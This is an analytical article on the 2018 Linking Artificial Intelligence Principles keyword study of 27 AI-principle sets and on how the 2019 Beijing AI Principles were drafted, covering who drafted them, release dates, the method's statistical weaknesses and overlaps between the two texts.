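# Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles and the drafting of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles

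## The two projects and the people behind them

Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP) is a database and text-analysis project that compares published sets of AI principles. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, started it in 2018 with his colleagues Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu. The Beijing AI Principles are one such set, made up of 15 short statements on how people should develop, use and govern AI. Zeng was the lead drafter, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government, released them in May 2019.

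Within about six months, Zeng surveyed the world's AI principles and led the writing of a new set. Neither his research center nor the main English-language press reports of the release stated that the survey informed the drafting, so that connection is an inference, though a natural one. The surviving record is mostly about people and dates.

### Sets of AI principles

A set of AI principles is a public list of the values that its issuer wants people to follow when they build or use AI. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) used a similar definition in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. They included guidelines, codes and initiatives on the general governance of AI, but left out technical standards and the older rules for robots. They called each document a "proposal", whoever issued it. One proposal consists of three rules from the head of a research institute. Others come from the British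 House of Lords, Google and a global trade union federation.

By December 2018, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles included 27 proposals: 13 from academic, non-profit and non-governmental bodies, 10 from companies and 4 from government bodies. By the years listed, 2 date from 2016, 13 from 2017 and 12 from 2018. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) put the worldwide total at 76 or more by the end of October 2020. Neither figure is a complete count, so some of the growth may reflect longer searching.

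These documents responded to worries about AI systems already in use. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) pointed to software that helped officials decide on parole, automated lending that could turn down applicants unfairly, and a fatal crash in China in which a Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognize a road sweeper. So many organizations responded with lists of principles probably in part because a list is easy to issue and binds nobody. TechNode made roughly that complaint in *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019), asking for concrete technical detail instead of statements that everyone could agree on.

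Chinese organizations had published little of this kind. According to TechNode, senior figures at Baidu and Tencent had described their companies' principles in speeches during 2018, but neither company had published them. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* reports that an official standards institute had recommended three ethical considerations in a 2018 white paper. LAIP's 27 proposals included only one from China, the Harmonious AI Principles (HAIP) of 2018. Zeng wrote them, according to *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list of credits from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs.

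Before the Beijing text, Zeng had both compared other people's principles and written some, which complicates any argument about influence. An idea that appears in both the LAIP paper and the Beijing text could have come from the comparison, or Zeng could have held it already.

### Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles

All three LAIP authors listed the Institute of Automation as their affiliation. Zeng also listed the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University, where he held a fellowship from 2018 to 2020. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, his task as a fellow was to analyze the global landscape of AI principles and how developers could build them into the whole life cycle of AI models and services.

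A research center of the Ministry of Science and Technology funded LAIP through a project on the social ethics of AI. The same ministry backed BAAI and later set up the committee that wrote China's national principles. So the ministry was funding work on AI ethics before the Beijing Principles existed, although nothing in the acknowledgement suggests that it commissioned LAIP to prepare for such a document.

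Visitors to the LAIP website can search the collected proposals by keyword, or search by paragraph to find principles with similar meaning. According to the center's page *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, users can also compare proposals by keyword, topic or paragraph. The paper also includes the authors' own count of the topics each proposal covers.

Zeng and colleagues' stated purpose was to synthesize existing proposals. They held that none was complete, and that joining them in a comprehensive framework would be better than adopting any single one. Strictly, this is a reason to connect the existing 27 sets of principles, not obviously a reason to write another. But they ended the paper with suggestions for "future research and proposals", so they expected people to go on writing principles and had views on what new ones should contain.

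### The release of the Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing text opens with a short preamble, followed by seven principles on research and development, three on the use of AI and five on its governance. The preamble presents them as an initiative, and they have no legal force. BAAI was new at the time. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science commission and Haidian District launched it in November 2018, a month before the LAIP paper.

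TechNode noted that the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, neither wrote nor endorsed the Beijing AI Principles. It wrote that the science ministry had "very likely" approved their publication, a guess based on the ministry's support for BAAI.

According to a note in the center's copy of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, BAAI led the release and several bodies endorsed the text the same day: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry alliance known as AITISA. The list is open-ended. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) gave the same names but said they had "jointly unveiled" the principles with BAAI, and added that the alliance involved firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode then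 counted those firms among the endorsers. The center's note records an endorsement by the alliance, which is weaker evidence that each company had agreed to the text.

Accounts also differ on the date. Xinhua reported on Sunday 26 May that the principles had been unveiled the day before, and the center also gives 25 May. TechNode gives 28 May, as do New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the national principles with a short introduction, and *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a reprint of the text in a German data-protection journal. The later date probably refers to the web posting rather than the ceremony. Wu and colleagues cite BAAI's page for the principles with the note "updated 2019 May 28", and writers abroad would have read the text there. The reprint's opening sentence also matches TechNode's almost word for word, so the sources for the later date are not all independent.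 The page for China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is dated 28 May but puts the unveiling on 25 May, which shows how easily the two dates could be confused. For the release, 25 May is the better date.

The Beijing AI Principles are easy to confuse with UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019), which dates from the same month. The UNESCO text is the outcome document of an intergovernmental conference held on 16–18 May. It deals with education policy, and BAAI did not issue it. The names are even more alike in Chinese. Wu and colleagues call the BAAI text 人工智能北京共识, literally the "Beijing Consensus on AI", while the UNESCO document is *人工智能与教育北京共识* (2019), which adds only "and education".

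| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Zeng, Lu and Huangfu publish the LAIP paper | Zeng and colleagues |
| 27 January 2019 | The paper appears at a workshop on safe AI at the AAAI conference | International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance |
| March 2019 | The science ministry sets up its expert committee on AI governance | New America |
| 16–18 May 2019 | Conference in Beijing on AI and education | UNESCO |
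| 22 May 2019 | The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, releases its AI principles | TechNode |
| 25 May 2019 | BAAI and its partners unveil the Beijing AI Principles | Xinhua |
| 28 May 2019 | Date on BAAI's web page for the text | Wu and colleagues |
| 31 May 2019 | A Chinese industry alliance releases a draft pledge on self-discipline | New America |
| 17 June 2019 | The ministry's committee issues the National Governance Principles | New America |

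### Who drafted the Beijing text

Zeng works mainly on brain-inspired AI, and in 2019 he was deputy director of a research center on that subject at the Institute of Automation. New America also lists him among seven members of the science ministry's committee. The minister said in May, the month BAAI released the Beijing principles, that this committee was drafting national ones.

His position at BAAI is less clear. Xinhua called him "BAAI director", but later profiles give him the narrower job of heading BAAI's center for AI ethics. They disagree on the center's name. The Berggruen Institute calls it "AI Ethics and Governance", GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, calls it "AI Ethics and Safety", and LCFI, a Cambridge research center on the future of intelligence, calls it "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development" and lists Zeng as founding director. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿*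 (2019), a report on BAAI's conference that October, names Zhang Hongjiang as chairman of the academy. This does not refute Xinhua, since an institute can have both a chairman and a director. The profiles are the stronger evidence, and Xinhua probably shortened a longer title.

Zeng has since moved further into AI safety. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and founding director of a municipal laboratory on safe AI. He was still dean when he lectured at Peking University in the 2025–2026 academic year, according to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*.

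The center's list of credits, the most specific evidence about the drafting, names Zeng as lead author of the Beijing AI Principles, "with participation from Enmeng Lu". Two of LAIP's three authors therefore worked on the Beijing text. The list does not name Huangfu for that document. It does credit him for two sets of principles from 2022, so the omission most likely means he had no formal part in 2019, though a list like this would not record informal help.

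The center is Zeng's own, so its credits are worth checking against other accounts. In *Yi Zeng*, an interview for *National Science Review*, Jia (2020) wrote that Zeng "jointly led the drafting" of both the Beijing principles and the national ones. The phrase fits the national text well, since the center claims only that Zeng was "one of the main authors" of it. Less than three weeks after the Beijing principles were released, TechNode called Zeng "one of the key authors" of that text. The technology adviser Danit Gal called him "one of the drafters" in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. None of these descriptions rules out a lead drafter with helpers, but they suggest that there were more helpers than the one person the center names.

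Gal gives the fullest description of the process, though it is short. She writes that BAAI drafted the text "in a multi-stakeholder consultative process" with the science ministry's backing. She had some contact with the people involved, as a notice from Zeng's center lists her as a speaker at the first workshop of a China-UK research center that he led, in November 2019. But she names no participants, meetings or earlier drafts. She also describes the making of the industry pledge in the same words, so the phrase may be a general label for how such documents are produced.

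Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, makes the stronger claim that the universities, the two academy institutes and the three internet companies were "involved in drafting the code". Xinhua lists the same organisations at the unveiling, and a reporter could easily have mistaken endorsers for drafters. The claim is true of the Institute of Automation, because Zeng and Lu worked there. For Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, it rests on this second-hand report.

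The drafting of the national principles is slightly better documented. New America reported that outsiders appeared to have contributed, including the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who reportedly sent written recommendations to the committee's first meeting. No comparable outside contributor is named for the Beijing text. Zeng's remarks to Xinhua at the release were about dialogue and cooperation with other countries and did not cover how the group had worked.

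Wu and colleagues, whose survey is one of the Chinese accounts, were well placed to know, since Huang sat with Zeng on the ministry's committee. They describe LAIP as the work of BAAI researchers. The LAIP paper does not list that affiliation, and the description probably reflects Zeng's later post. They mention BAAI's release of the Beijing principles and LAIP's keyword study in consecutive sentences but do not connect them.

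## What the 2018 comparison of AI principles measured and found

CSER's *SafeAI 2019*, a Cambridge research center's page on the workshop, lists the LAIP paper among the short poster papers, and it leaves out details that a full study would give. Zeng and colleagues chose ten topics, picked search words for each, and counted how often those words appeared in the 27 proposals. They used the counts to rank the proposals and to compare three kinds of issuer. They also made three recommendations for future principles, but did not base all three on the counts.

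### The 27 proposals

Zeng and colleagues generally included a proposal only if it listed its principles item by item and presented them as its issuer's values. They then extracted the text that directly concerned the issuer's points, usually the titles of the principles, and added comments from the original where a title made no sense alone. The counts therefore describe edited extracts, and the researchers' judgment about how much comment to keep could affect them, because a longer extract is more likely to contain any given word.

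| Group | Issuers |
|---|---|
| Academic, non-profit and non-governmental (13) | Future of Life Institute (the Asilomar AI Principles), IEEE, the US policy council of the ACM, Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, University of Montreal, Stanford University, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, HAIP, The Public Voice, The Future Society, Partnership on AI, UNI Global Union, Information Technology Industry Council |
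| Government (4) | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (two), the British House of Lords, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies |
| Industry (10) | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Microsoft's chief executive, IBM (two), Sage, SAP, Sony |

The groups are not clearly separated. The Information Technology Industry Council represents technology companies but is in the non-profit group, while OpenAI is in the industry group, although a footnote in the paper acknowledges that it called itself a non-profit. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey of 84 guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, used a separate label for alliances of private companies. The ten industry proposals come from eight companies. Of the four government proposals, two come from one Japanese ministry, one from a chamber of parliament and one from an advisory group.

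LAIP's comparison included only one Chinese proposal, HAIP, which is a weak basis for comparing China with other countries. Chinese texts were also scarce in the much larger collection in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), where they made up 11 of 200 documents, or 5.5%, against LAIP's 3.7%. The two figures are not independent, because *Worldwide AI Ethics* used LAIP's database as one of its two main sources. It dated 61 of its documents to 2018, five times as many as LAIP had for that year. Some of the gap comes from its wider definition, which included practical tools and robotics, but LAIP had clearly collected only part of what existed.

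### From keywords to word vectors

Zeng and colleagues started with 57 hand-picked keywords:

| Topic | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Humanity | beneficial, common good, dignity, education, freedom, human-centered, human-friendly, human right, human value, humanity, well-being |
| Collaboration | collaboration, cooperation, dialogue, partnership |
| Share | equal, equity, inequality, inequity, share |
| Fairness | bias, discrimination, fairness, justice, prejudice |
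| Transparency | audit, explainable, intelligible, opaque, predictable, trace, transparency |
| Privacy | control the data, data protection, explicit confirmation, informed, notice and consent, personal information, privacy |
| Security | confidential, cyberattack, cybersecurity, hacks, security |
| Safety | control the risks, controllability, human control, safety, test, under control, validation, verification |
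| Accountability | accountability, responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence, super intelligence |

AGI is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and ASI, or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds them. The lists are uneven, so a proposal can match "humanity" in eleven ways but "accountability" in only two. A text about liability or redress would count toward accountability only if the next step added those words.

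That step was meant to catch different wordings of the same idea. It used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. The method comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and Chen, 2013). *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes a version in which a program adjusts the numbers as it learns to predict which words appear near each other. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Zeng and colleagues used vectors that Google had already trained on news. According to *Sentence Similarity Measures for Fine-Grained Estimation of Topical Relevance in Learner Essays* (2016), the training text contained 100 billion words, and the set gives 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

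The similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) gives as:

$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the vectors point in more similar directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that "fairness" is (2, 1, 0), "unfair" is (1, 1, 0) and "rainfall" is (0, 1, 3). For "fairness" and "unfair", the top line is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and the lengths are √5 and √2, so the score is 3/√10, or about 0.95. For "fairness" and "rainfall", it is 1/√50, or about 0.14.

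For each keyword, Zeng and colleagues ranked other words by this score and read down the list until they reached one whose meaning was obviously different. They discarded that word and everything below it, then added some phrases of similar meaning. Choosing the cut-off by eye is defensible because no single score marks where words stop being related. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) found that even randomly chosen pairs of words from a collection of physics papers had some similarity on average. But the rule is fragile, because one unrelated word near the top of a list removes every related word below it. News writers often use "share" to mean company stock, for example, so the list for that keyword may have ended early. Another reader might have stopped at a different word, and Zeng and colleagues report no check by a second person.

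The two extended lists in the paper add only words that share a root with the original keyword. "Collaboration" gained collaborations, collaborative, collaboratively, collaborate, collaborates and collaborating. "Fairness" gained fair, fairer, unfair and unfairness. A simple search for word stems would have found all of these without vectors.

### Topic coverage and the rankings

Zeng and colleagues then worked out each proposal's topic coverage:

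$$\text{topic coverage} = \frac{\text{number of topics mentioned at least once}}{10}\times 100\%$$

SAP's principles covered seven of the ten topics, or 70%, missing share, accountability and AGI/ASI. A topic counts as covered if any of its search words appears once, so a passing reference to privacy scores the same as several paragraphs on it.

One proposal covered all ten topics. HAIP tied for 7th place with eight, and SAP's proposal tied for 14th with seven. If ties share the highest available place, as they usually do, five proposals covered nine topics, seven covered eight, and fourteen covered seven or fewer. Nearly half of the proposals therefore mentioned at least eight of the ten topics. The scores are close enough that a difference of one topic can move a proposal several places.

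A second ranking ordered the proposals by the share of keywords each contained. Eight of its top ten were also in the top ten for topics. SAP's proposal came 10th because it discussed collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety at length. According to the paper, low coverage may reflect a different emphasis and does not prove that the issuer failed to consider a topic.

Zeng and colleagues also reported that the extended keywords found more topics, and concluded that the analysis had become "more accurate and robust". The extra matches do not establish that, because a longer list of search words cannot find fewer topics, whether or not the new matches are correct. Testing accuracy would mean comparing the matches with the judgment of people who had read the documents. Such a comparison can take a lot of work. For *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and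 colleagues, 2021), two people coded each of the 112 documents separately and then spent more than 40 hours in total discussing their disagreements.

### Companies, governments and non-profits

Zeng and colleagues next compared how often the three groups mentioned each topic. Companies mentioned collaboration more than the others did, and mentioned security and privacy less. Governments mentioned security more, and mentioned accountability significantly less than academia did. The paper's text reports no difference on safety.

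The paper tests these gaps with t-tests, which estimate how often a gap at least that large would appear if the groups did not really differ. It counts a result as significant if this estimate, the p-value, is below 0.05. Ten topics and three pairs of groups allow 30 comparisons, and an average of 1.5 would be significant even if no real differences existed. In that case, if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The paper mentions no correction for this. A common one divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it here to about 0.0017. The paper describes five differences across four topics, probably too many for all to be due to chance, but the tests overlap and there is no way to tell which differences are real.

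The government results are the least reliable. They average only four texts, so any one text can easily shift them. Two of the four came from the same ministry, and its usual wording could explain much of the low score on accountability.

Schiff and colleagues compared 54 public-sector documents, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organizations. They scored 25 topics as absent, mentioned in passing or treated in substance. Privacy, transparency, and safety and reliability were among the five most prominent topics overall, and the three sectors agreed that all five were important. This casts some doubt on LAIP's finding about companies and privacy, although Schiff and colleagues measured depth of treatment and LAIP measured frequency. They also found that governments stressed unemployment and economic growth, which LAIP could not have detected because it had no topic for either.

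On average, the company documents covered 12 of the 25 topics, compared with 16.6 for public-sector documents and 15.5 for those from non-governmental organizations. The company documents were also much shorter, at 14 pages compared with 39 and 46 respectively. Differences in length can distort any topic count, though LAIP's use of extracts would have reduced this problem.

Zeng and colleagues tentatively suggested that companies avoid privacy and security because these are sensitive subjects for them. Dotan (2021), in *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles*, took up the idea and argued that lists of principles may reflect the interests of whoever writes them. This is plausible, but self-interest could equally lead a company to mention privacy often, to reassure its customers. Schiff and colleagues interpreted companies' emphasis on trust and social responsibility similarly, as a wish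 to show that they take these issues seriously. Because self-interest could explain both avoiding a topic and mentioning it often, testing this explanation requires evidence from outside the documents.

### Words with more than one meaning

Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the same word can mean different things in different sets of principles. In the Asilomar principles, "race" refers to an arms race, which they would put under collaboration. In the principles of UNI Global Union, a trade union federation, it appears beside gender and sexual orientation and belongs under fairness. "Self-improvement" can refer to the danger of an AI system improving itself or to a duty that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence sets for researchers. Neither term is among the 57 keywords, so these examples illustrate a risk of miscounting but don't show actual errors in the count. The keywords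 do include "test", "trace", "share" and "informed", which all have ordinary uses that have little to do with the topics they are counted under.

Transparency is harder to compare because people may want to see how a system reaches decisions for different reasons, such as checking whether it is fair or finding out why it failed. The Asilomar principles separate these two purposes as "Judicial Transparency" and "Failure Transparency". Zeng and colleagues found that other proposals usually addressed only one purpose or mixed the two, but they counted all of these uses alike.

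Two issuers can also use a word in the same sense and still want opposite things. Corrêa and colleagues give an example from an earlier survey. A 2018 Chinese white paper accepted that AI could obtain more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper wanted the public to understand enough to consent properly. Neither document is among LAIP's 27, but a keyword search would probably mark both as covering privacy. Mittelstadt (2019) warned of this danger in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, writing that agreement on high-level principles can hide "deep political and normative disagreement".

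Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, sees the same variety as a strength. He applied LAIP's keyword scheme to a later version of the database, with more than 100 frameworks, and found convergence on themes such as fairness, privacy and safety. He argues that fairness might come from individual rights in one tradition and Confucian social harmony in another, but that it matters more that both see it as a question worth addressing together. This convergence is a reasonable basis for starting a conversation but weaker evidence of agreement, because sorting texts under shared headings tends to produce common themes.

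### What the recommendations rest on

The paper's case for a comprehensive framework, in which proposals "complete each other", depends on none of them already being complete. Zeng and colleagues repeated this premise on their center's website in April 2019, a month before the Beijing release, writing that no set could be "perfect and complete for every scenario". The coverage figures only partly support it, since one proposal covered all ten topics. The specific positions quoted in the paper are better evidence. For instance, the Montreal Declaration extends concern to "all sentient creatures", which a count of ten broad topics would miss.

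But some of the positions conflict. The Japanese society's guidelines allow for an AI that follows them to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". IEEE, the engineering association, wanted AI systems to always remain subordinate to human judgment and control. A framework could record both views, but anyone writing rules would have to choose between them, and the paper offers no method for doing so.

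Zeng and colleagues end with three recommendations for future work and proposals. Their call for long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence has the clearest basis in the counts, because most of the 27 proposals mentioned neither. Schiff and colleagues later found AGI and existential threats among the least covered topics in their larger collection. Most documents that did raise the subject called it uncertain or unrealistic, and LAIP's method would have counted such a dismissal as coverage. The counts can show that the topic was rare, but whether issuers should plan for it is a separate judgment. Zeng and colleagues argue that they should, because early planning lets people prepare for risks.

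Their call for academia and industry to strengthen safety is harder to derive from the data. They wrote that government organizations had recognized the issue but many AI companies had "not taken this seriously", yet they reported no significant difference between the groups on safety. Dotan read the same chart and put safety among the companies' leading themes. The claim may still be true of what companies did, which a study of published principles could not show. The gap on security may also have influenced the wording, since Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, but this is only a guess because the paper treats them as separate topics.

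The remaining recommendation is to replace human-centered design with "harmonious" design, which would consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The counts can show that human-centered language was common, and Dotan lists humanity among the top themes of all three groups. But none of the ten topics measures harmony between humans and AI, so the analysis could not have shown whether it was missing. The view of future AI behind this recommendation is also disputed, as the paper records. IBM's principles stated that such systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". The recommendation is the authors' own view, and "harmonious" was already in the title of HAIP.

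## The Beijing text read against the 2018 recommendations

Zeng and colleagues published their three recommendations in December 2018, and the Beijing AI Principles touched on all three subjects five months later. The wording is closest on AGI and superintelligence. The two texts also agree on safety, but so do many other texts. The Beijing text adopts only part of what the paper proposed on harmony.

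Comparing the wording takes some care because the LAIP paper is in English and the Beijing text exists in both Chinese and English. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp, who worked from the Chinese, found no significant difference between the versions apart from some mistranslations. Two English copies have almost identical principles, but their preambles differ slightly. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance copy has "community of common destiny", while the German journal's reprint, *Beijing AI Principles*, has "human community with a shared future".

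### Safety

Zeng and colleagues called for more work on safety, complaining that AI companies' products "will directly bring potential risks for society". The Beijing principle whose title is closest to this concern is "Control Risks", which calls for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems in order to protect data, the systems themselves and their surroundings.

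"Be Responsible" arguably matches the complaint about companies better. Under it, researchers and developers should consider the risks "brought in by their products" and take concrete steps to reduce them. Both passages place the duty on the people who make the products, while "Control Risks" doesn't specify who should act.

Neither match is strong evidence of influence, because safety was already a common subject. "Controllability" and "control the risks" were among LAIP's search words, but Chinese policy documents used similar language. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for study of "robot alienation and safety supervision", according to *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), which Zeng co-wrote. The industry pledge of 31 May 2019, which New America translated, contains the phrase "secure/safe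 and controllable" and also mentions the maturity and robustness of systems. Its drafters could have borrowed from the Beijing text, but they had only six days. It seems at least as likely that both groups of drafters used phrases already common in policy documents.

### AGI and superintelligence

The match on long-term planning is much closer. Zeng and colleagues used the phrases "long-term strategic design", "long-term planning" and "potential risks". The Beijing principle, called "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the "potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence, and adds that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI remains beneficial. Few earlier proposals covered the subject, so routine borrowing from them is a weaker explanation here than for safety.

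The Beijing text also gives long-term planning some prominence. The preamble lists it alongside research, development, use and governance, although the principle is only the last of the five on governance. The commitment is mild, however. Research "should be encouraged" and designs "should be considered", whereas under "Control Risks" efforts "should be made".

The Beijing principle also covers "Augmented Intelligence", an addition that did not come from LAIP's search words and looks like Zeng's own. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) describes it as extending human beings through technologies such as brain-computer interfaces. In his 2020 slides, Zeng grouped the three things the principle covers under the label "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings". The LAIP paper quotes IBM's aim to "augment human intelligence", but IBM meant tools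 that help people.

The shared phrases are therefore less informative than they first appear. Zeng was lead author of both texts, and people reuse their own wording.

### Harmony and optimizing symbiosis

In the paper's third recommendation, for "harmonious" design, Zeng and colleagues treated future AI as a living system alongside humans. Their reason for recommending it was that human society was about to be transformed.

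The Beijing principle "Harmony and Cooperation" is mainly about institutions. It calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organizations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governance and jointly cope with the impact of AI. This is to be done "with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'", a phrase the text does not define. The cooperation is among people managing AI, not between people and AI. greentfrapp read it this way, summarizing the principle as "cooperation between different fields and organizations".

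Zeng gave the phrase a wider meaning. In her essay for Nesta, Danit Gal reported his explanation that it refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, where all life forms evolve in harmony rather than in competition. She added that it is especially relevant to dealings between humans and machines. In his slides, Zeng traces the idea to Confucian harmony, which he dates to about 500 BCE, and applies it first to the self, family and government, then to races and countries, and finally to humans and AI. He also compares it with the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. The slogan "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" shows that he does not mean uniformity. Read this way, the Beijing principle is much closer to the paper's recommendation, but a reader would need to know what Zeng meant.

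Other parts of the text remain human-centered. Under "For Humanity", AI research and development should "serve humanity" and conform to human values, and developers must respect "human privacy". This is closer to IEEE's view that AI should stay subordinate to people. The preamble, "Do Good", "Adaptation and Moderation" and "Long-term Planning" go beyond human interests by mentioning benefits to nature or the environment, but none of the 15 principles mentions any interest that an AI system might have.

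Zeng seems to have noticed the difference himself. A slide that sorts visions of AI between "human centric" and "ecology/cosmos centric" puts the Beijing principles under "AI for Sustainable Development" and lists "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" separately.

#### The Harmonious AI Principles

The stronger version of the idea is older than the LAIP paper and appears in Zeng's own Harmonious AI Principles (HAIP). Gal (2019) discussed HAIP in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a chapter on whether people in China, Japan and South Korea regard AI as a tool or a partner. According to Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter, the aim of HAIP is harmony between humans and AI through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. It includes the ideas that AI should have privacy and that humans should not show bias against machines.

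HAIP tied for 7th place on topics in the LAIP rankings, with eight of the ten, but came only 16th on keywords because, in the paper's words, it covered the topics "without going through much of the details". Harmony, its most distinctive idea, was not one of the ten topics and so did not count toward its rankings. The paper cites HAIP's author only as "HAIP Initiative" and does not mention Zeng's role. A reader could easily have taken the recommendation on harmony as a conclusion from the comparison, when Zeng, the paper's lead author, had already proposed something similar.

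The same ideas reappeared after the Beijing text. In 2023, Zeng, Lu and Sun wrote that AGI and superintelligence "have life", and set out duties for both humans and these systems. Humans should respect the systems' privacy, provided that this does not endanger human safety, and should not discriminate against them. The systems should respect human privacy and must not harm people. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng also used "optimizing symbiosis" for a step beyond risk prevention.

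So Zeng held a stronger view before and after 2019 than the Beijing text expresses. The most likely reason for the difference is that universities, national institutes and an industry alliance were going to endorse the text, and many of their members would have objected to privacy rights for machines. Gal also found that Chinese policy was moving toward guidelines that treat AI as a tool, while local practice and culture experimented with treating it as a partner. But no earlier draft of the Beijing text is public, so we cannot check whether someone removed a stronger passage or Zeng never proposed one.

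### Principles outside the recommendations

If "Be Responsible" counts as a safety principle, 11 of the 15 Beijing principles correspond to none of the three recommendations. The wider comparison could still have influenced those 11, which we can roughly check using LAIP's 57 hand-picked search words. The table counts different forms of the same word as matches and leaves out "benefit", which appears throughout the Beijing text.

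| Beijing principle | Subject | Matching LAIP search words |
|---|---|---|
| Do Good | Benefits to society and the environment | well-being |
| For Humanity | Human values, dignity and rights | humanity, human value, dignity, freedom, privacy |
| Be Ethical | Trustworthy design | fairness, bias, discrimination, transparency, explainable, predictable, trace, audit, accountability |
| Be Diverse and Inclusive | People whom AI developers easily neglect | none |
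| Open and Share | Open platforms, shared benefits, no data monopolies | share, equal |
| Use Wisely and Properly | Users' knowledge and the prevention of misuse | none |
| Informed-consent | Consent, and ways to withdraw data and services | informed |
| Education and Training | Help in adapting to AI | education |
| Optimizing Employment | Caution about AI that greatly affects jobs | none |
| Adaptation and Moderation | Rules that keep pace with AI | none |
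| Subdivision and Implementation | Detailed guidelines for particular uses | none |

"Be Ethical" stands out for containing nine of LAIP's search words, including five of the seven for transparency. Five principles contain none. Even in the others, some of the most concrete provisions have no counterpart on the list of search words. The LAIP paper does not discuss the call in "Informed-consent" for mechanisms to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens, or the warning in "Open and Share" against data and platform monopolies.

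The drafters may have taken some of this directly from the proposals they had collected. The *Asilomar AI Principles*, a set of 23 published in 2017, include the research question of how automation can increase prosperity "while maintaining people's resources and purpose". "Optimizing Employment" covers the same subject, but it urges caution in promoting AI that could have a huge impact on jobs. The link is stronger for the "malicious AI race" in "Harmony and Cooperation", because the Asilomar principles also warn of a race, and Zeng and colleagues had discussed a word in that passage as an example of ambiguity.

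Part of the Beijing text's structure may have come from Japan. Of the two Japanese ministry proposals in LAIP, one covered AI research and development and the other the use of AI. The first two headings of the Beijing text, "Research and Development" and "Use", follow the same division. But making a technology and using it are such obvious categories that the drafters could have chosen them independently.

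Chinese policy language probably explains more of the general wording. The Beijing preamble calls for the "healthy development" of AI and a community of common destiny. New America's translation of the National Governance Principles of June 2019 also opens with "healthy development" and the need to "better coordinate the relationship between development and governance", which is close to the Beijing principle that governance should match the state of development. Wu and colleagues also wrote of "a human community with a shared future". The national principles came too late to be a source, and Zeng, who helped write them, may have carried over some wording from the Beijing text. But the slogans were official, so he would not have needed a survey of foreign principles to find them.

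"Subdivision and Implementation" contains one phrase that may be connected to Zeng's work on LAIP. It calls for applying principles "through the whole life cycle" of AI, and the Berggruen Institute used almost the same phrase to describe his fellowship. But the institute's profile of him also mentions his seat on the science ministry's committee, which did not exist until March 2019, so the description may be no older than the Beijing text.

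### Three explanations of the overlap

The simplest explanation is that most of the shared content was already common in AI principles by 2019. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that the Beijing principles and others around the world "show substantial overlap on key challenges", and cited the LAIP paper in support. Their examples were benefit to humankind, respect for privacy and dignity, and fairness and transparency, which come from the Beijing principles "Do Good", "For Humanity" and "Be Ethical". Any well-read group of drafters would probably have included these even without LAIP. However, this explanation does not account for "optimizing symbiosis", and only weakly accounts for the principle on AGI and superintelligence.

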